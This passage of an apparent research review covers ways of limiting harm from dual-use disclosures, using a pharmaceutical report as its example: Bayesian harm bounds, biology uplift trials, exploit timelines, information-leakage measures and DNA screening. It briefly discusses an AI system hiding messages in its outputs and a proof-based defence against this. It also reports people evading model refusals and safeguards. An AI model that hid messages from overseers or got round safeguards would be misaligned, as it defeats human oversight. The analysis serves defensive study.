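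It seems best to limit both the harm each output adds and the total harm. The limit on the total matters most for irreversible disclosures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about AI models. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded, so earlier downloadable models are a poor excuse for releasing a more dangerous one.

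### Choosing which readers to model

Every calculation so far has assumed that somebody knows how readers behave. Treating their behavior as nondeterministic avoids that assumption but blocks most dual-use answers. Measuring harm relative to silence does not reduce the number blocked, because the worst-case reader wants to kill, lacks only the finding, and would never have found it elsewhere. For that reader, Y_1 is 1 and Y_0 is 0, so the attributable harm is 100%.

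The modellers could exclude some readers by assumption, for example everyone without a laboratory. They could also use probabilities, or ranges of probabilities. Dalrymple wanted the programme's modelling language to combine sets of possibilities with probabilities for this sort of case. Suppose a thousand people will read the report, and the experts can agree only on the following illustrative ranges:

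- Between one in a million and one in 10,000 readers want to poison people.
- Between 1% and 10% of those have the other skills and materials they need.
- Between 50% and 100% of that group would not have found the information elsewhere.

Multiplying the low figures gives an added risk of 0.0005%, and multiplying the high ones gives 1%. If the company's limit is 0.1%, the low estimate is 1/200 of the limit and the high estimate is ten times the limit. A sound proof must use the high estimate, so the gatekeeper blocks the report. Experiments that measure uplift could narrow the last two ranges, but they would not show how many readers want to kill.

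Researchers have begun to build models of this kind for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much language models add to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers attackers of different abilities in scenarios ranging from phishing to espionage. Phishing is common enough to provide plenty of data, but poisonings by readers of pharmaceutical reports are too rare for that.

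A release can also change who makes an attempt. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), AI attracts less skilled people to the kinds of intrusion that only elite attackers used to try. Most of these newcomers fail, and they succeed less often than experts, but their attempts still add to the total harm. Similarly, a report that made poisoning look easy might tempt people who had never considered it. An estimate of the rate of malice based on data from before the release would then be too low.

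### A cautious Bayesian limit

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that is less extreme than assuming the worst reader but more cautious than trusting a single estimate. The method starts with a list of theories about how the world works, each with a prior probability. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the theories that predicted them well, which gives each theory a posterior probability.

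The method rests on a fact about the true theory. Misleading observations can make it look less likely for a while, but seldom by very much. For any chosen failure rate δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. From this, Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the real probability of harm:

The probability of harm is at most the largest value of (posterior of i × P(harm according to i)) over all theories i, divided by (δ × prior of the true theory).

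Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, so the denominator is 0.0005. The leading theory has a posterior of 99%, and under it the chance that the report leads to a poisoning is 0.01%. Its term in the formula is about 20%, so the limit cannot be lower than that, even though the report is very safe under this theory. If another theory has a posterior of only 0.2% but the chance of a poisoning under it is 50%, its term is 200%, and a limit above 100% does not constrain a probability.

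A second version of the method ignores theories that have become too improbable and uses the worst forecast among the rest. In this example, the guarantee holds only if the cutoff is below 0.05%. The pessimistic theory is therefore still included, and the limit is 50%. Only evidence that made the pessimistic theory less plausible would lower the limit. Judging by the record of disputed publications, years without a known misuse provide such evidence slowly.

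The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list, and choosing a safe cutoff requires some idea of that theory's prior probability. Both conditions are doubtful for theories about a report's readers. The formula also limits the total probability of harm after an output, not the part that the output adds. In the earlier example, a correct limit could not be below 3%, although the probability of harm would have been 2% without the output.

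Later plans use similar ideas. Dalrymple updated his programme to also accept some estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only in the limit, provided their developers used adversarial training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it and could estimate whether another system's actions were dangerous. It too would need good theories of human readers to judge the drug report.

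### Whether anyone can model the readers

Some critics doubt that such theories are possible. Andrew Dickson, who expects no strong near-term guarantees from formal verification against the most serious AI threats, gives the example of a chatbot whose answers might become misinformation. A recipient could post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. The modellers cannot know which, so they cannot tell whose minds to include in the model. Dickson also warns against reading too much into past successes. Engineers proved that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain faults, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

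Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because its developers must then convince others that it matches reality. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and does not oppose formal verification in general. But he would rather researchers did threat modelling directly, by asking what worries them and why they think it would or would not happen.

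Ammann has replied that a model needs to be sound, not exact. She suggests that one could prove a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because a sound overapproximation usually excludes some acceptable cases.

Her reply is persuasive for viruses, at least in principle, because scientists could list the proteins on the surface of human cells and check each one. There is no comparable list of what a person might do with a fact. "A reader may do anything physically possible" is a sound description of human behaviour, but a system that relied on it would again block nearly every useful report.

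Ammann accepts much of this. She considers the approach less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes the total predictable. If each of a million patients has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing a medicine, the number who do so will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. If the expected number of poisoners among a report's readers is 0.01, there will probably be none, and the company is mainly concerned with the unlikely case that there is one. Ammann and her critics therefore disagree less about the poisoner than their general positions suggest.

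An analyst using direct threat modelling would still have to ask who might want the finding, which other steps that person could manage, and how soon they would have found it on their own. But the analyst could leave one of these questions unanswered and still give the company useful advice, such as removing the explanation of the side effect. A verifier would need a probability or a set of possibilities for each answer before it could prove anything.

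## Evidence on how much and how soon disclosures lead to misuse

A verifier would need four numbers to estimate the harm that the drug-research report adds. They are the share q of readers who would try to misuse the finding, the gain u in their chance of success, the fraction F(t) of successful misuses that happen within t months, and the average harm s from one success. For N readers, the expected added harm by month t is roughly

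N × q × u × F(t) × s.

This assumes that readers act separately and that a would-be poisoner gains as much as the volunteers in an experiment. Researchers have measured u in biology and F(t) in software, but they have mostly had to ask experts to estimate q and s.

### Early trials of the gain in ability

In an uplift trial, some people can use an AI model and the internet, others can use only the internet, and researchers compare their results on the same tasks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. They wrote answers to five research tasks about creating a biological threat, and a random half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts who graded the answers did not know who had used it. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88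 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

Neither gain was statistically significant, but a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. The biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the public version had more safeguards, so refusals may explain part of the gap between the groups.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams plan an attack, some with AI models and some without. Judges scored the feasibility of each plan on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least that large would be common even if the models made no difference. The highest score went to a team that focused on getting around the models' refusals, though one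 team is weak evidence.

### Larger effects on paper than in the laboratory

Later models helped much more with written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of biology problems. Ten alternated between using AI models and using only the internet, and the other 47 worked under one condition throughout. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts tried, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

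The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people may gain more as they get better at using them. Safeguards made little difference, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

Developers' own trials also found gains. Zhang and colleagues recount that notable uplift in Anthropic's tests contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, but that trials of that period had only about eight to ten participants. Anthropic reported that in a 2026 trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, average scores were 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully viable.

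Good written answers do not necessarily lead to success in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question, which was run for the non-profit Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave a random half access to the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, in addition to the internet. Participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus.

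Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

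On measures of partial progress, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In one core task, growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model that estimated the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the others' at 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% baseline, that interval gives a change of between −2.0 and +8.9 percentage points. A cautious verifier would have to set u to at least 8.9 points, although the observed change was slightly negative.

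### Why the novices failed

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial participants' notebooks and AI transcripts and found that bad advice explained part of the failure. Some readers of the trial had taken the failure as evidence that the need for practical know-how protects against misuse by novices with chatbots.

One planning step required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed it, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the laboratory work that followed. But the notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the laboratory stage may have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%). The models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the other 27 people.

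Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial's results only partly fit this view. In the internet-only group, 55% learned to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard, but roughly 94% of participants failed to complete the whole sequence.

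A year after its trial found no measurable effect, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The paper's examples show what a model can explain, whereas the trials measured what people managed to do with the explanation. Both kinds of evidence matter to the drug company, but only the trials provide an estimate of u.

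### From a whole model to one report

All these trials measured how much it helps to have a model to consult. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day and could ask again whenever something went wrong. A poisoner with the drug-research report has only one document and can't ask it questions, but the document contains a new finding that a model trained earlier may be unable to provide. The trials therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on u for the report.

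The company could try to measure u directly by giving some volunteers the report with the finding and others the report without it, but that would disclose the finding to volunteers. OpenAI reduced this problem in its trial by basing each task on a different process and biological agent, which is impossible when testing one particular fact.

Time is another obstacle. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published reflections by one of the laboratory trial's senior researchers. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. The drug company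 cannot reverse the disclosure, even partly, once its chemists have read the report.

The volunteers also did easier work than a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require anyone to acquire materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But a real attacker might have more time, skill or helpers, so the trial could be wrong in either direction.

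The comparison group also goes out of date quickly. In 2025 it had the internet but no AI, whereas a poisoner in late 2026 who never sees the report can still use a capable model. The report adds little if the model can work out the finding, but it adds more than it would have before if the model can supply everything except the finding. In the earlier example with three pieces of knowledge, a report that supplied the hardest piece added 44 percentage points to the poisoner's chance of obtaining all three. If AI raises his chance of finding the middle piece from 0.5 to 0.8, the same report adds 71 points.

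Some newer tests leave out the human. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. As models take over more of the work, a novice's lack of laboratory skill will be a weaker indicator of the risk.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

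The best data on how soon misuse follows disclosure come from software, because security firms and governments record when attackers first exploit a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone misuse a program). Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes one widely quoted series in reports such as *M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026). The series gives the average time from the release of a patch, which repairs the flaw, to the first known attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) collects the figures.

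| Year | Average days from patch to first exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

A negative time to exploit means that the attack came before the patch. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) concludes that attackers now routinely strike before defenders can patch. That is true of the flaws that attackers exploit, but the series leaves out all the others. It also averages attacks that came before a patch with attacks that came after one. If attackers exploited half the flaws 30 days before the patch and half 16 days after it, the average would be −7, although every attack that followed a patch took 16 days. Attackers who exploit a flaw before anyone has published it usually found it themselves, so their speed can't be used to estimate how fast people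 act on a disclosure.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures something closer to what a verifier needs, the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. The mean is much higher because a few flaws reach the list long after publication. Including the time officials take to list a flaw makes the delay before exploitation look longer, while leaving out flaws that attackers have yet to exploit makes it look shorter.

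Most flaws never reach the list. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, but these were 0.8% of the serious flaws disclosed that year. If the median of five days applies to the same flaws, about 0.4% of serious flaws reach the list within five days of publication. A company that releases one finding has to consider both likelihood and timing, since misuse may be unlikely but could follow within days if it happens.

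AI has probably shortened the delay further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 31 August, in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software using two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents started with an empty workspace and achieved their first real break-in within four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, using a cheap model with downloadable weights. Attacks on the PHP flaws of October 2026 also began within days, some before the official disclosure.

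Evidence suggests that such cases are still exceptional. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July on research by the security firm VulnCheck. One of the firm's researchers said that AI was for now helping people find flaws more than exploit them. A 1% rate is close to Rapid7's figure for serious flaws in general. It is compatible with the evidence on speed, because AI could make the few attacks that occur much faster without making any given flaw more likely to be attacked.

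AI also reduces how much a disclosure has to contain to enable misuse. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what the flaw involved. This is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. The example also makes the announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI of unnamed cryptographic weaknesses look somewhat riskier, although a flaw in a mathematical algorithm is presumably much harder to rediscover than a bug.

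Poisonings would almost certainly take longer. An attacker can test a software exploit within minutes and copy it for nothing, whereas a poisoner needs materials, equipment and practice. In the Active Site trial, eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory were not enough for most participants. A one-month horizon would include most of the exploitation Rapid7 recorded but might miss nearly every poisoning. Too few poisonings based on published research have been recorded to estimate F(t) for them.

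### How many readers would misuse a finding

AI companies can observe misuse directly, but nobody can calculate q from the counts and examples they publish. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it had enough detail about. Turning this count into a share of users would require the number of legitimate users and the number of malicious users who went undetected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases up to August 2026, but the company picked the most notable ones and warns that they are not typical.

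Even a well-documented case can leave the user's intent unclear. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. One group was tied to a military research institute, and some researchers had hidden their location to get around Anthropic's restrictions. Koblentz, the biodefence scholar who had criticised the horsepox research, told her that the evidence could not establish a link to any weapons programme. He noted that people hide their location to keep weapons work secret, but also to get the best available tool for ordinary science. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of which it judged to be ordinary civilian science.

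When Claude refused to help the group with the military connection, it sent its request to another company's model, which had weaker safeguards. Counting one system's refusals may therefore overstate how much harm they prevent.

Better records would help only slowly, because q is probably tiny. Suppose a company could follow every reader of its reports and found no poisoner among N of them. To be 95% confident that the share is below q, it would need

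(1 − q)^N ≤ 0.05, which means that N must be about 3/q.

Ruling out the possibility that one in 10,000 readers would misuse the information would take about 30,000 harmless readers, and ruling out one in a million would take about 3 million. Those readers would also have to resemble the people who eventually see the report. An absence of misuse among pharmaceutical chemists would be weak evidence of safety if somebody posted the finding on a public forum.

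### How much harm a misuse would do

Published estimates of severity mostly concern epidemics. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a model based on historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of people with bachelor's degrees in science and engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is the value of s in this model.

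Other estimates come directly from surveys. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of these experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

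A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tested such judgements by asking 77 people who did not know the outcome of the Active Site trial to predict it. The median virologist expected 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but may know no biology, gave a median of 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking of the two groups is uncertain, but the result shows that knowing a subject does not guarantee good estimates of what novices can do in it.

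The same 77 people estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 65 who took a second survey, the median fell slightly, to 0.2%, after they learned the trial's result.

The respondents also gave estimates for other possible results. Their median risk would be 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded in a future trial, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These answers roughly fit a fixed risk of 0.2% plus 0.1 percentage points for every 5% of novices who succeed. On that reading, the respondents attributed about two thirds of the present risk to causes that novices' skill doesn't affect, presumably including laboratory accidents, which the survey counted. If so, a verifier that multiplied the whole baseline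 by a measured uplift would overstate the effect.

None of these figures gives s for the drug-research report, because a poison does not spread from person to person. One poisoning would probably do far less harm than an epidemic, but the company would need its own toxicologists to estimate that harm, and their estimate might be no more accurate than the virologists' predictions about the trial.

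The company can still reduce the expected harm without knowing q or s. At least at first, it controls N by choosing who receives the report, and it can lower u by removing details that help a poisoner more than they help the chemists. Since the formula is a product, halving u halves the estimate whatever the other numbers are.

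## Limiting how much information an output carries

Removing details from a report makes it less useful to a poisoner only if someone knows which details the poisoner needs. Another method, from computer security, is to limit how much a program's output can reveal about a secret. A gatekeeper can enforce some of these limits without predicting what readers will do, because they apply only to what leaves the system.

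### Noninterference and controlled release

The strictest limit, *noninterference*, requires that a program's secret inputs have no effect on its public output. Let s and s′ be any two values of the secret, p any public input and y any output. For a program that uses chance, as language models do, noninterference means that

P(y | s, p) = P(y | s′, p).

If the secret is the company's toxicology records, the probability that the assistant writes any given report must be the same whatever the records contain. Someone who reads the report then learns nothing from it about the records.

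*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for AI agents and a proof, in the proof checker Lean, that every agent written in it satisfies a form of noninterference. Like almost all such security guarantees, this one does not cover what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. An assistant could therefore satisfy it and still reveal that the records mention a poison, by freezing whenever they do.

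Noninterference is too strict for the drug-research report. The assistant could not send a warning to avoid compound 17, because that warning depends on the toxicology records. Noninterference is also too lax because, like the labelling scheme for datasets, it would not stop a dangerous finding that the assistant had worked out from published papers alone.

Controlled release, which security researchers call declassification, relaxes the rule by letting chosen information through. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), researchers sort such policies by what a program may release, who may release it, and where and when the release may happen. The drug company might let the assistant name a compound to avoid but not explain why. The name could appear only in the report, after a toxicologist has approved its release and the safety tests have finished. *Agent libOS* describes a system that applies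 rules like these to AI agents, but the system cannot control what a recipient does after delivery.

Permitted information may also reveal what is being withheld. *MNC* (2026) examines groups of AI agents that exchange messages. Redacting the messages and restricting access to individual facts could preserve the agents' performance, but the messages still allowed substantial inference about the private information. To find out whether a redacted report has the same problem, the company needs a way to measure what the report reveals.

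### Measuring leakage

Quantitative information flow treats a program as a channel that gives the probability p(y | x) of each output y for each secret x. Leakage is how much the output increases a recipient's knowledge of x.

The oldest measure of leakage is mutual information, the average number of bits that the output reveals. This average can be misleading when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a password consists of 64 random bits. One program always prints the first 8 bits. Another prints the whole password an eighth of the time and otherwise prints nothing. Both leak 8 bits on average, but an attacker who sees the first program's output still has almost no chance of guessing the password, while the second program reveals all of it one time in eight.

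*Min-entropy leakage* distinguishes the two programs. As *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) explains, it corresponds to an attacker who may make exactly one guess:

leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing correctly after the output / chance before it).

By this measure, the first program leaks 8 bits and the second leaks about 61.

Leakage depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. The *capacity* of a channel is its largest leakage over all possible prior beliefs, and for min-entropy leakage it has a simple formula:

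capacity = log₂ (the sum, over all outputs y, of the largest p(y | x)).

For a program that doesn't use chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different outputs. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a password check, which can only accept or reject. If the password is 64 random bits, one check reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. If the attacker has reason to think acceptance and rejection are equally likely, the check reveals one bit, which is the capacity.

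Capacity is attractive for a gatekeeper because the limit it sets holds whatever the reader already knew. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes the "miracle" theorem, which extends this limit to other ways of scoring a guess, such as giving partial credit for a near miss. The limit therefore also holds whichever part of the secret the reader wants.

The drug company could replace the assistant's report with a form on which it marks one of forty compounds. The form has a capacity of log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, so it can multiply a reader's chance of guessing any secret by at most forty. That is too little to smuggle out a recipe, but if the reader already had a one in forty chance of guessing a secret, the form could reveal it with certainty. The method works badly for prose because a thousand-word report can carry thousands of bits, and a limit that large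 would prevent almost no disclosures.

### A unique answer or none

A capable AI system might hide messages in an innocent-looking output, for instance through its choice of words. To limit this, Ammann has proposed that the gatekeeper accept an answer only with a proof that it is correct and a second proof that no other answer is. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit.

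Many useful questions have several good answers. For these, Ammann suggests giving up some rigour and capping the entropy of the choice, which is the average amount of information it carries. If eight compounds meet the specification, the assistant has nine options including declining, so its choice can carry up to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The company could also make the answer unique by asking for the least toxic of the eight and settling ties alphabetically.

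The one-bit limit applies to what the system can choose, which may be much less than what a reader learns. "What causes the side effect?" may have exactly one correct answer. Let Q be the question, A its correct answer and Y the system's output. Ammann's two proofs ensure that

H(Y | Q, A) ≤ 1 bit,

where H is entropy. But a reader who does not know A can learn as much as H(A | Q), which is the whole finding. The proposal is therefore a defence against a deceptive AI system, and it would let an honest one release the finding to anybody who asked the right question. To hold the reader to one bit as well, the company would have to allow only yes-or-no questions.

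### When one bit is the hazard

A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, but even that can be hazardous. Suppose the chemists ask whether any compound in a certain family can cause the side effect in healthy people. A yes contains no method for a checker to find, but a poisoner could learn from it that a search would succeed, which makes it an idea hazard.

A discoverer may need to reveal little to show that a result is true. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with about a twentieth of the hardware in earlier estimates. They withheld the two quantum circuits (programs for a quantum computer) behind their estimate and instead published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that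 a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They wanted to give defenders a trustworthy estimate without giving attackers a method. Babbush and Neven (2026) argued in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a bare announcement would not have been enough, because unsupported claims of this kind can themselves undermine confidence in a currency.

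The secret lasted two months, until *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented a design with similar resource requirements. It used about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. By September, an open challenge called *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) had produced circuits with lower reported requirements than either design, although the groups count resources somewhat differently.

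Gidney (2026), whose discovery Google had been protecting, explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* why he had not expected it to stay secret through the year. He argued that announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find one because people no longer worry that the effort is hopeless. He cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals also learn from an announcement whom to threaten.

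The episode doesn't isolate the effect of disclosing one bit, because the proof also gave the sizes of the circuits, which set a target for others, and Gidney admits that anyone could have worked out the key ideas from his team's earlier papers. He concludes that researchers should publish such results openly. That may be right in his field, where nobody yet has a machine that could run the attack and defenders need a long time to switch. For a poisoning method, the same evidence supports more secrecy. If an announcement can lead to rediscovery within months, it may be too dangerous even to mention that an unpublishable method exists.

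Anthropic and OpenAI revealed less in their December 2026 announcement, since they named no algorithm and published no proof. But they still narrowed the search for anyone else by recommending the newer standards and stating that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on another branch of cryptography.

### A limit on many answers together

Limiting each output separately is not enough, because people can combine acceptable answers into something unacceptable. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define a limit that covers several answers at once.

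Let A be the set of answers to a hazardous question that nobody should learn from the system. Before using it, a reader believes each answer a with probability p(a). After k exchanges with the system, recorded as h, the reader believes it with probability p(a | h). The leakage is

the sum, over all a in A, of p(a | h) × log (p(a | h) / p(a)).

With logarithms to base 2, a reader whose belief in the dangerous answer rises from 10% to 90% gains about 2.9 units. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the gain is only 0.03 units. Belief rises ninefold in both cases, but the second reader still doesn't believe the answer. The formula ignores any increase in confidence about permissible answers, which mutual information would count.

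A mechanism is a rule for deciding what the user receives. It satisfies the *(k, ε) bound* if the expected leakage is at most ε for every set of k questions and every prior belief that the designers consider.

Checking every set of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition theorem for a mechanism that limits each single answer to ε without looking at earlier exchanges:

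leakage from k answers ≤ kε + D.

D measures how much the answers depend on one another in ways that the reader's beliefs about the hazardous question do not account for. It is zero if, given those beliefs, the model's answers are fixed or independent. Otherwise the total may exceed kε, so a verifier would also need a limit on D. In a related approach, *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) derives limits on a large system's leakage from the leakage of its parts, since calculating leakage for the whole system can be very slow.

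One mechanism that satisfies the bound answers at random. It gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank, where

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from one answer),

or 1 if that ratio is above 1.

Suppose an answer about the side effect could leak 2 units. A reader who considered four explanations equally likely would gain that much by learning which was true. If the company allows 0.1 units, the assistant answers 0.1 / 2 = 5% of the time. If that allowance must cover ten independent queries, each gets 0.01 units, and the assistant answers 0.5% of the time. Someone who asks all ten then has about a 4.9% chance of getting any answer, which is no better than the 5% chance from a single query with the full allowance.

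The chemists pay for this protection. If a blank is worthless to them, the mechanism preserves exactly a fraction t of the assistant's usefulness, which is 5% for one query and 0.5% for each of ten. A cleverer mechanism might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for all of them. What an honest user can learn from one answer is at most

ε + U + V.

U is the part of the user's question that would remain open even if the answer to the hazardous question were known. V is how much the output teaches about permissible answers to the hazardous question. The limit uses whichever hazardous question and prior belief make U + V smallest. If knowing the cause of the side effect would tell the chemists exactly which compounds to avoid, U is zero, and any hint about which compounds to avoid is also a hint about the cause. If the chemists mainly want to know which compound cures the disease,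 U is large, and the bound need not restrict them much.

The random mechanism seems a poor choice for an irreversible disclosure, even where its average leakage is low. Like the program that usually prints nothing and sometimes prints the whole password, it gives the reader the complete finding in 5% of cases, and later blank outputs do not undo the disclosure. If a thousand people each ask once, about fifty will get the finding, and any of them can tell the others.

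The bound also depends on which prior beliefs the designers consider. A reader who thought a thousand explanations equally likely would gain about 10 units from learning the true one, which would reduce t to 1%. If the designers set no limit on how little a reader may know, the possible gain has no upper limit and the assistant never answers. The designers therefore have to assume something about what readers already know, even though they no longer have to model what readers will do.

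### Lists, refusals and counterexamples

A gatekeeper needs some description of the dangerous findings it is meant to block, so it can itself become a source of disclosure. Anyone who stole that description would have the findings in a single file.

The company could instead store a *hash* of each finding, a short code that is easy to compute from a text but hard to reverse. This fails when there are few possible findings. If every finding is one of 10,000 known compounds, a thief can hash all 10,000 names and see which match the stored codes.

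SecureDNA, a free system that screens orders for manufactured DNA, searches for short sequences, which someone could recover from ordinary hashes by hashing every possible sequence. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe its solution in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. Its hashes depend on a secret key divided among several servers. In one arrangement, computing a hash takes any three of five servers, and none of them can see the sequence. The DNA manufacturer sends the hashes of an order to a database, which also holds only hashes, and learns whether there is a match. The servers limit the rate of queries so that nobody can try every possible sequence. By design, no one has a readable copy of the whole list of hazardous sequences.

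Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs of real orders and found no random false alarms. But the secrecy of the list depends on the query limits, and Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found a way around those limits in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. Although the cryptography was sound, the login procedure verified the identity of only one side, so under some conditions an impostor could pose as a legitimate manufacturer. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed this.

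SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. The exceptions are the few newly discovered hazards. The drug company's finding is like these, so keeping it secret would matter more.

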